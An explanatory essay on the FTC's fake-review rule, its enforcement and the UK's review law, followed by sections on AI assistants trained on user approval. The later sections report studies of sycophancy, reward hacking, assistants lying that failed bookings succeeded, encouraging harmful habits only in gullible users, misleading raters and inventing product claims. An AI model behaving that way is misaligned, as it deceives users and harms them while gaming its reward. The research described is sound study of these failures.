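Under the "should have known" standard, a business can't protect itself by not asking questions. If a restaurant pays an agency for 50 glowing reviews in its first week, the owner can't easily claim not to know where they came from.

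A reward that depends on a review's sentiment is illegal even if the reviewer is sincere. Sellers in the Facebook groups broke this standard because they gave refunds only for five-star reviews. The condition can be implicit. For example, a card that offers $10 to customers who tell Amazon how much they love their new kettle has no stated star requirement, but a buyer who dislikes the kettle wouldn't expect to receive the money.

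Most of the clauses apply to businesses, which the rule defines as people or companies that sell products or services. That includes someone who sells reviews for a living but probably not a customer who writes one dishonest review for a refund, so most of the legal risk falls on the seller.

The clauses on insiders have a gap that matters for small businesses. They cover a company's officers, managers, employees and agents, and these people's spouses, parents, children and siblings, but not cousins or friends. Suppose a restaurant owner asks friends who have never eaten there to praise it, and gives them nothing in return. The owner hasn't bought the reviews, because buying means giving something of value, and the friends aren't insiders. If the friends write the reviews themselves, it is hard to see which clause the owner has broken, although Section 5 might still apply. Owners who trade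 reviews are in a worse position, because the rule counts a review given in exchange as payment.

The clause on company-controlled sites is aimed at cases like a mattress company secretly running a site that ranks mattresses. It doesn't stop the company from collecting customer reviews on its own website.

The suppression clause prohibits a business from suggesting that its website shows most or all of the reviews it gets while withholding some for being negative. The business can still withhold obscene, irrelevant or apparently fake reviews if it treats praise and criticism alike. It could probably also publish only praise under a heading that makes clear it selected the reviews.

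The clause on threats covers groundless legal threats, physical threats and intimidation. It also covers knowingly false public accusations made to get a bad review taken down, such as a hotel calling a guest a thief. A business can still threaten to sue if it has a real legal claim, such as defamation.

### What the rule leaves out

A shop can offer every customer $5 for a review, good or bad, without breaking the rule. The review clubs that Amazon banned in 2016 would therefore mostly have been legal under it. One member of the public asked the FTC to ban all payment for reviews, which the agency considered beyond the scope of the rule. But evidence from Amazon and eBay suggests that payment can make reviews more favorable even when the seller asks only for an honest opinion.

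Hiding a payment can still be illegal under Section 5. In a 2026 case, the FTC alleged that Publishing.com had used positive reviews without disclosing that employees or the owners' relatives had written some of them and that it had rewarded the writers of others. The FTC brought this allegation under Section 5 rather than the rule, Mondaq reports.

Review gating also falls outside the rule. The suppression clause doesn't apply, because the customers who were screened out have not submitted a review that the business could withhold. The clauses on buying false reviews and getting them from insiders exempt "generalized solicitations to purchasers", which protects a hotel that emails all its guests if one of them lies in a review. A hotel that emails only happy guests might not qualify, but it would need the exemption only if the reviews were false, and gated reviews are usually sincere. Gating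 is still risky under Section 5, as the FTC warned review-management companies about selective requests in 2022.

The rule also seems not to cover paying a customer to delete a bad review. Its clause on rewards covers the "writing or creation" of reviews, and its clause on removal covers threats. The omission is strange because deleting a one-star review usually raises an average more than adding a five-star one. The FTC has challenged the practice anyway. It alleged that NextMed, a telehealth company, offered gift cards for removing negative reviews and approved some refunds only if customers removed theirs, according to JD Supra's *FTC Finalizes Deceptive Advertising, Cancellation, and Review Practices Settlement with Telehealth Company*.

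The rule places few obligations on platforms. Consumer Reports wanted explicit restrictions on them, but the FTC replied that the rule was about those responsible for "inarguably unfair or deceptive" practices. A platform that merely hosts reviews is exempt from the clauses on buying false reviews and getting them from insiders. Amazon therefore doesn't break those clauses by leaving a seller's fake reviews online for months.

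The exemption doesn't protect a platform that distorts ratings itself. In late 2024, the FTC charged the review platform Sitejabber with presenting ratings as if they came from customers who had experienced a product or service. Many came from people surveyed just after they ordered, before they had received their purchase. Without the survey reviews, one business would have averaged 2.19 stars, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform with Misrepresenting Product Reviews*. Like app ratings collected during onboarding, the survey ratings came too early to measure quality. The conduct did not fall squarely within the rule, and the proposed order required no payment.

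The FTC also dropped a clause about reusing reviews, which would have covered sellers who make reviews of one product appear to be about a substantially different one. On Amazon, a seller can do this by listing two products as variations, as if they differed only in color or size. The products then share a page, so a new one can start with thousands of reviews of an old one. The FTC had already challenged this practice without such a clause. In 2023, Bountiful, which sells vitamins and supplements, agreed to pay $600,000 over such listings, according to Revision Legal.

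### Costs and objections

The FTC expected the rule to help shoppers make better purchases, save them time and make competition fairer for honest businesses. It argued that a law-abiding business would not need to do anything, because the rule requires no reports or records. It expected the costs to come from cautious owners who decide to check whether they comply.

The FTC's upper estimate of the rule's compliance cost for small businesses was $860.95 million. The United States has about 34.75 million small businesses, and earlier research found that 74% had at least one Google review, which gives 25.71 million businesses. The FTC assumed that each owner would spend an hour on compliance, at an estimated $33.48 an hour. It thought the real cost would be much lower because most owners would not spend the time.

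The rule would need only fairly modest benefits to cover that cost. In the 2024 draft of their study, Gandhi and colleagues estimated that fake reviews cost shoppers about $0.24 per purchase in the markets they simulated. If the rule prevented a tenth of that loss, it would cover the $861 million after about 36 billion similar purchases, or roughly 100 for each American. But the tenth is only an assumption, and the actual benefit depends on how much the rule deters fake reviews.

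The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association representing over 700 media companies, brands, agencies and technology companies, disputed that compliance costs would be minimal. At hearings in February and March 2024, it relied on two surveys of its members, with 18 and 19 responses. Only a few respondents estimated their costs, and none explained how. Carol Fox Foelak, the administrative law judge who presided, called this a "minute sample".

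Foelak decided that the evidence could not establish whether the costs would be minimal, so she did not side with the FTC either. She had noted earlier that even costs more than double the FTC's assumption would arguably not change the outcome. That argument is reasonable if the rule deters a fair amount of fraud, but the hearing did not test whether it does.

The association also feared that businesses would be penalized for reviews by people they knew nothing about. The exemptions for general requests and for hosting address much of this concern, as do the several clauses that apply only if the business should have known about the problem. One member of the public objected that small companies would bear almost all the costs. The FTC replied that only a minority would choose to spend time on compliance.

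The commissioners approved the rule 5–0 in August 2024, according to Everything-PR News' *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026).

### Enforcement since December 2025

The FTC took its first public enforcement action under the rule 14 months after the rule took effect, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. On December 22, 2025, the agency announced warning letters to ten companies, which it did not name. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Companies* gives two examples of the conduct at issue: paying employees for five-star reviews they obtained from friends and family, and obtaining reviews from people with no experience of the company's products or services.

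In its warning letters, the FTC said it had "reason to believe" that each company was violating or had violated the rule, but it made no formal findings. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) asks the company to describe how it will comply and has the full rule attached. Attaching the rule could make penalties easier to win later, because a company that keeps violating it can hardly claim ignorance of it.

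On the same day, the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate reviews. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) explains that the FTC found Rytr was not responsible for any fake or false reviews. The rule still covers AI-generated reviews, so a restaurant owner who has a chatbot write a positive review from an invented customer breaks it just as if they had written the review themselves.

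In April 2026, the FTC brought a case against TruHeight, which sold supplements that it said made children and teenagers taller. The FTC alleged that TruHeight's employees and vendors wrote some of its reviews, and that the company offered customers free products or discounts for five-star reviews. TruHeight also allegedly used fake social media profiles to post positive comments on its own pages. According to the National Law Review, the FTC's complaint specifically identified conduct that occurred after the rule took effect.

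MyChesCo's *FTC Bars TruHeight Growth Claims, Imposes $750,000 Payment* reports that TruHeight and its two principals settled and must pay $750,000. The FTC order also bans TruHeight from misrepresenting reviewers and from paying for reviews that express a particular sentiment. The payment equals the maximum penalty for about 14 violations of the rule, but the case was largely about unsupported health claims, so it is hard to tell how much of the payment was for the reviews.

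In the next case, the Department of Justice, on behalf of the FTC, and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company, on May 11, 2026, seeking civil penalties. The company presented itself as a home repair business but employed no technicians, according to the summary of the complaint in Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. Its listings gave local phone numbers and addresses near customers' homes. The complaint alleges that the company created more than 15,000 fake business profiles on Google, according to Olshan's *DOJ and Illinois AG Target Alleged “Fake Local” Lead Generation Scheme*.

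The FTC says the company used fake five-star reviews to dilute one-star reviews from real customers. A listing with 10 one-star reviews would need 30 fake five-star reviews to reach an average of four. Minnesota's attorney general filed a parallel case in state court on the same day, according to GALA's *FTC and State AGs Target Reviews and Deceptive Business Listings*.

Two later cases combine allegations about reviews with other allegations. In October 2026, a federal court temporarily halted Digital Forensics Corporation, which charged thousands of dollars to help victims of sexual blackmail. The FTC alleged that the company did not provide the promised services and used deceptive review practices (*FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme*, 2026).

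On November 24, the FTC announced that the clothing retailer Shein would pay $100 million to settle allegations about shipping times, product reviews and the origin of its cotton. Among other things, the order prohibits Shein from suppressing negative reviews. The company said the agreement was not an admission of liability (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). On December 3, Hooke (2026, *Shopped at Shein?*) still described the settlement as proposed. The payment is about 24 times Fashion Nova's, but Fashion Nova's case was only about reviews.

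In all four of these cases, the FTC also accused the company of deceiving customers about what it sold or delivered. Pursuing such companies is a sensible use of limited staff, since they probably do the most harm, but the owner of a decent restaurant who buys ten reviews therefore has little reason to expect a lawsuit. The businesses that received the ten warning letters may be more ordinary, but the FTC didn't name them, so other owners can't learn much from their example.

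### Duties on platforms in the UK

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 makes platforms responsible as well as sellers. Its provisions on reviews, which took effect in April 2025, ban submitting or commissioning a fake review, or one that conceals an incentive, whatever the review says. Anyone who publishes reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep out fakes and remove those that get through. Publishing reviews in a misleading way, for example by hiding the negative ones, is also illegal.

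| | US rule | UK Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reward for a review, whatever it says | Not covered, though Section 5 may apply | Banned |
| Platform that does little about other people's fakes | Exempt from the main clauses if it merely hosts reviews | Breaks the law if its steps are not reasonable and proportionate |
| Who imposes a penalty | A court | The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), without going to court first |
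| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation | £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The maximum American penalty rises with the number of violations, so a small company that buys 1,000 reviews could in theory owe $53 million. The British maximum is a more serious threat to a large platform because it rises with the size of the company.

The case for a duty on platforms is that they have information nobody else has. Amazon can see which accounts review the same products, and Yelp can see when many reviews come from a single internet address. Sellers have good reason to hide these signs, and a regulator would have to ask for the data. Platforms also have only a limited commercial incentive to remove fakes, and the threat of a fine could strengthen it.

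Platforms may remove too many honest reviews. A platform that risks a fine for missing fakes, but not for hiding honest reviews, has a reason to make its filter stricter. Yelp's filter already seems to count heavily against people who have written few reviews. The words "reasonable and proportionate" let the CMA consider such mistakes, but make it harder for a platform to know when it has done enough.

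The CMA had been investigating Google and Amazon under older consumer law since 2021. In 2025, Google agreed to improve its detection of fake reviews and to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that used fake reviews to boost their ratings. Amazon agreed that year to similar measures against fake reviews and against sellers who attach reviews of one product to another, a practice the FTC had dropped from its rule.

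Cochrane (2026) reports in *Direct consumer enforcement* that by October 2026 the CMA had opened 20 investigations under its new powers. Since April 2026, it had settled seven cases, imposed fines of over £11.8 million and ordered companies to pay consumers over £2.3 million. These totals cover consumer law in general, and the six newest investigations include an airline and a parking company, so the totals do not measure how strictly the CMA enforces the provisions on reviews.

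### Whether the laws have reduced fake reviews

No published study seems to have measured how either law affected the number of fake reviews. The FTC predicted that deterrence would be the rule's most important benefit.

In theory, even a small chance of the maximum American penalty should be enough. A seller who cares only about money will not buy a fake review if:

π·k·F > g

Here g is the profit from the review, F is the penalty, π is the chance that a court imposes it, and k is the share of the penalty that the government collects. For a review that earns the seller $10 and a penalty of $53,088, π needs to be only about 1 in 5,300 if the government can collect the full penalty, and about 1 in 530 if it can collect only a tenth.

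The value of k may be close to zero for many Amazon sellers, since many of those who recruited reviewers in the Facebook groups were in mainland China. π also looks low, since the FTC has publicly named only a few companies in two years. But deterrence depends on the chance that sellers perceive, and an owner who reads about a $53,088 penalty may well overestimate it.

The rule is probably most effective against established American companies with lawyers and a reputation to lose, but these companies may not be the worst offenders. Among restaurants and hotels, chains and large owners already showed fewer signs of cheating than small independent businesses.

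Platforms' own figures can't show whether the rule has reduced review manipulation. Yelp issued somewhat fewer alerts for manipulated reviews in 2025, the first full year of the rule, than in 2024. Fewer businesses may have cheated, or Yelp may have caught fewer of those that did.

Researchers could test the laws with the methods they have used to study the fraud. To test the FTC rule, they could compare the reviews Yelp filtered for restaurants in the United States and Canada before and after October 2024. If the rule worked, filtered five-star reviews should have become less common in the United States relative to Canada, especially at independent restaurants with few reviews. The comparison would fail if Yelp changed its filter in only one country, or if AI-written reviews spread faster in one than the other.

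Counting recruitment posts in Facebook groups would avoid having to judge which reviews are fake. The counts from 2020 provide a baseline, though an old one. Sellers might respond to the rule by moving to more private groups, which would lower the count and make the rule seem to work even if they bought just as many reviews.

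## AI assistants trained on user approval

Companies that build AI assistants also collect ratings. ChatGPT users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, and paid raters compare pairs of answers. Developers use these ratings to change the product itself, by training the assistant to give more answers like the ones people rated highly, whereas shoppers use star ratings to choose between products.

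### How ratings train an assistant

An assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict text by training on a huge collection of writing. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next, the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores come from people's ratings. People can't score millions of answers, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to imitate their judgments.

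Like a seller, an AI assistant trained on user approval is rewarded for good ratings, but it can raise them without intending to. If agreeable answers score higher, training makes them more common whether or not they are right. Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy more narrowly as agreeing with a false belief that the user has revealed, which is easier to measure.

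Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Developers commonly train for the highest reward minus a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Suppose a share a of raters prefer the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers, and the reward model learns this preference exactly. Under the standard model of pairwise choices, the best result for the training process is:

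odds of the agreeable answer after training = odds before × [a / (1 − a)]^(1/β)

β is the strength of the penalty. If 55% of raters prefer the agreeable answer and the model gave it 20% of the time before training, the model will give that answer 27% of the time after training with β = 0.5, and 65% of the time with β = 0.1.

The comparison with sellers has limits. A seller who buys a review knows it is fake and can be fined for it, while an assistant may not know that it is winning approval without giving better answers, and its developer may not have noticed either. The developer can also change the reward used in training, whereas Amazon can't change what its sellers want.

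### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

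The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't estimate how much each change contributed.

A thumbs-up records how the user feels at that moment, so it has the same weakness as an app rating given just after a finished lesson. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to quit their job can rate the answer within seconds, but may not know for months whether the advice was good. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI seems to have ended up by accident with a bias similar to the one app developers create deliberately when they choose when to ask for a rating.

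OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't catch the update's sycophancy. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used ChatGPT. But the update had been trained partly to raise thumbs ratings, so a good result was weak evidence that the answers had improved. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

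OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But according to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, the team responsible for the model's tone warned that a version called "HH", which users returned to more often, was too sycophantic. If that is right, the company had a clearer warning than its own account suggests.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to block launches over bad behavior even when user metrics look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction may not help much, because people can stay satisfied with an assistant that flatters them. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,405 people that Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. After talking to a sycophantic AI about a conflict, participants were more convinced that they were right and less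 willing to apologize. They also trusted that AI more and were more eager to use it again.

### Singling out receptive users

An assistant can also learn to treat users differently depending on how they are likely to rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of the settings.

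Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for habits such as drug use, and the assistant learned to give it.

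Not all real users would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated this second experiment with only a few who did. Each conversation included background suggesting either a gullible, dependent user or an independent one. Even when only 2% of users were gullible and dependent, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the background did not directly describe these users as gullible.

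A simple calculation shows why so few are enough. Suppose harmful encouragement raises the ratings of receptive users by a and lowers those of other users by b, and receptive users are a share f of the total. An assistant that treats everyone alike gains from encouragement only if:

f·a > (1 − f)·b

With f = 2%, a would have to be more than 49 times b. But if the assistant can tell from the conversation which kind of user it is talking to, it can avoid the loss by encouraging only the receptive ones, which raises approval whenever a is above zero.

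This resembles review gating, which also treats people differently according to how satisfied they are. But gating leaves the service unchanged, whereas in the experiment the people who gave the most generous ratings also got the worst advice.

The assistant trained with users of whom 2% were receptive scored about the same on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks as it had before that training, presumably because the questions rarely contained the cues that set off its harmful behavior.

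The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing in safety data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

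The experiment shows that such targeting can arise, but not how common it is, because the users were simulated and the researchers decided what they would reward. Training on paid raters is less likely to produce it, because the model usually has no information about the person who will score its answer. Williams and colleagues compare their training method to that of recommender systems, which also learn from users' reactions.

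### Wrong answers that look right

Raters may approve of a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes this more common. The models answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

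| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval after RLHF | Wrong work accepted before RLHF | Wrong work accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | up 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on public votes | up 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with two simple tests as the reward | up 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

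After training, the share of correct work barely changed, but the question-answering models made up more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the few tests people thought to run, even when it was wrong. Five-star reviews bought through Facebook groups similarly supply convincing evidence, including a "verified purchase" label. Wen and colleagues attribute their result to Goodhart's law.

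Later work casts serious doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original study's code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the text. The reward model didn't see the passage. Because the model often couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, training could teach the model little except how to sound persuasive.

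Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then fixed these problems for the reward model trained on public votes and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Even then, reward did not rise at the expense of accuracy. The original result seems to depend on several details of the setup. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the cuts affected only about a third of the programming problems.

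*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argued that cutting long texts is common practice, and that withholding the passage simulates the situation of real raters who have no time to read it. The second argument is partly convincing, since people do ask assistants for help with documents they haven't read. But the original paper presented its setup as standard training, and the critics are right that a developer would normally try to fix such problems. The study is better evidence of what happens when nobody can check the work than of what RLHF usually does.

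### Publishing only the best score

Developers can also influence the ratings directly. Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking that AI companies use in their marketing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of about two million of these contests covering 243 models, found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025.

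This resembles review suppression, except that a company hides the scores of whole models. The practice can raise a score even if the versions are equally good. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

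The first pair also gives a rough idea of how much luck can add to a score. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If a company submitted 27 identical models with that margin, the highest score would be about 21 points above their true level on average. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so the best of them may really have been better, and private testing is a sensible way to find it. But reporting the same score that was used to pick the winner inflates the result. Scoring the chosen version on new votes alone would remove that inflation.

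Companies can also train their models on the kinds of questions that Arena users ask. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test made from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed Cohere's model less often than others. They therefore had a motive to find fault, but they disclosed it, and the experiment with identical models is easy to repeat. They recommended that the site permanently publish every score and limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time.

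### Sycophancy in 2026

*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. The study found that nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, grew stronger.

The 11 models in the Science study told users they had acted rightly 49 percentage points more often than people did, Lee reports. When given about 2,000 stories in which most readers of an online forum had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

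Researchers disagree about how much of this sycophancy comes from training on approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. The table shows their results averaged over the three models.

| What the test measures | After learning to predict text | After supervised fine-tuning | After training on preferences |
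|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Sharing the user's stated opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Flattering or avoiding criticism when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training, which raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This is good evidence that raters don't cause all of it. But the models tested had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants, and they learned from fixed collections of preferences rather than ongoing thumbs-up ratings like those OpenAI added to GPT-4o. A model can also pick up sycophancy early and become more sycophantic once its developer rewards approval more strongly.

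Raters favor agreement less than many people assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examines three datasets of human choices between answers. For each, it calculates how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Who chose between the answers | Gap for all claims | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or personal claim |
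|---|---|---|
| Paid workers imagining that they had asked the question (HH-RLHF) | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| People in five countries, in a project on differing values (Community Alignment) | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The last column matters most because a preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right. Arena visitors, the raters most like ordinary users, clearly preferred answers that endorsed invalid moral claims, while people in the Community Alignment project slightly preferred answers that didn't. The two groups saw different questions and answers, so the type of rater may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer that trains for a high Arena score may also be training for sycophancy.

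Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a cause of inappropriate agreement that doesn't require further training. When they placed a profile of the user just before the question, 14 models agreed inappropriately 7 percentage points more often. A past conversation had a similar effect even if it came from someone else, so the models were not just adapting to the user. Assistants increasingly store profiles and past conversations to personalize their answers.

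These findings suggest different remedies. Yang and colleagues would first change the data from earlier training stages, because changing only the preference stage would leave most of the sycophancy in place. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correction.

Many developers now also use AI judges in place of human raters. In an experiment with a small model, telling the judges to value qualities such as supportiveness and empathy led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than telling them to play those qualities down. The researchers had picked qualities that were likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen ones increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Rewriting the judges' instructions may therefore help, but probably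 only a little.

### AI agents as sellers

Businesses can also train AI on approval from buyers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Llama and Qwen, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. A model wrote competing pitches for each product, and 20 simulated buyers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the buyers thought of each pitch.

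Some of the trained models made up product details, even though they had instructions to stay truthful. For example, the description of a sports watch case did not mention silicone. The untrained model's pitch left out the material, but after the second kind of training, the model described the case's "soft and flexible silicone" as a selling point.

El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different versions of the training. The 14.0% is also relative to a low starting point, since the share of pitches with a misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Across the 1,024 products tested, that is about three more pitches, which could easily be chance. For Qwen, the share rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%, even though training barely improved its sales, so it is not clear that selling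 more required more deception.

El and Zou's other experiments, in which models competed for votes or for attention on social media, strengthen the case. Across sales, elections and social media, harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%.

El and Zou note that false claims like the one about silicone could violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, a consumer protection law. The FTC's rule on fake reviews would not cover such a claim, because a sales pitch is not a review. But a seller could apply the same training to reviews by rewarding a model for each sale that followed a review it wrote. This would train the model to write persuasive fakes without the seller having to tell it what to say.
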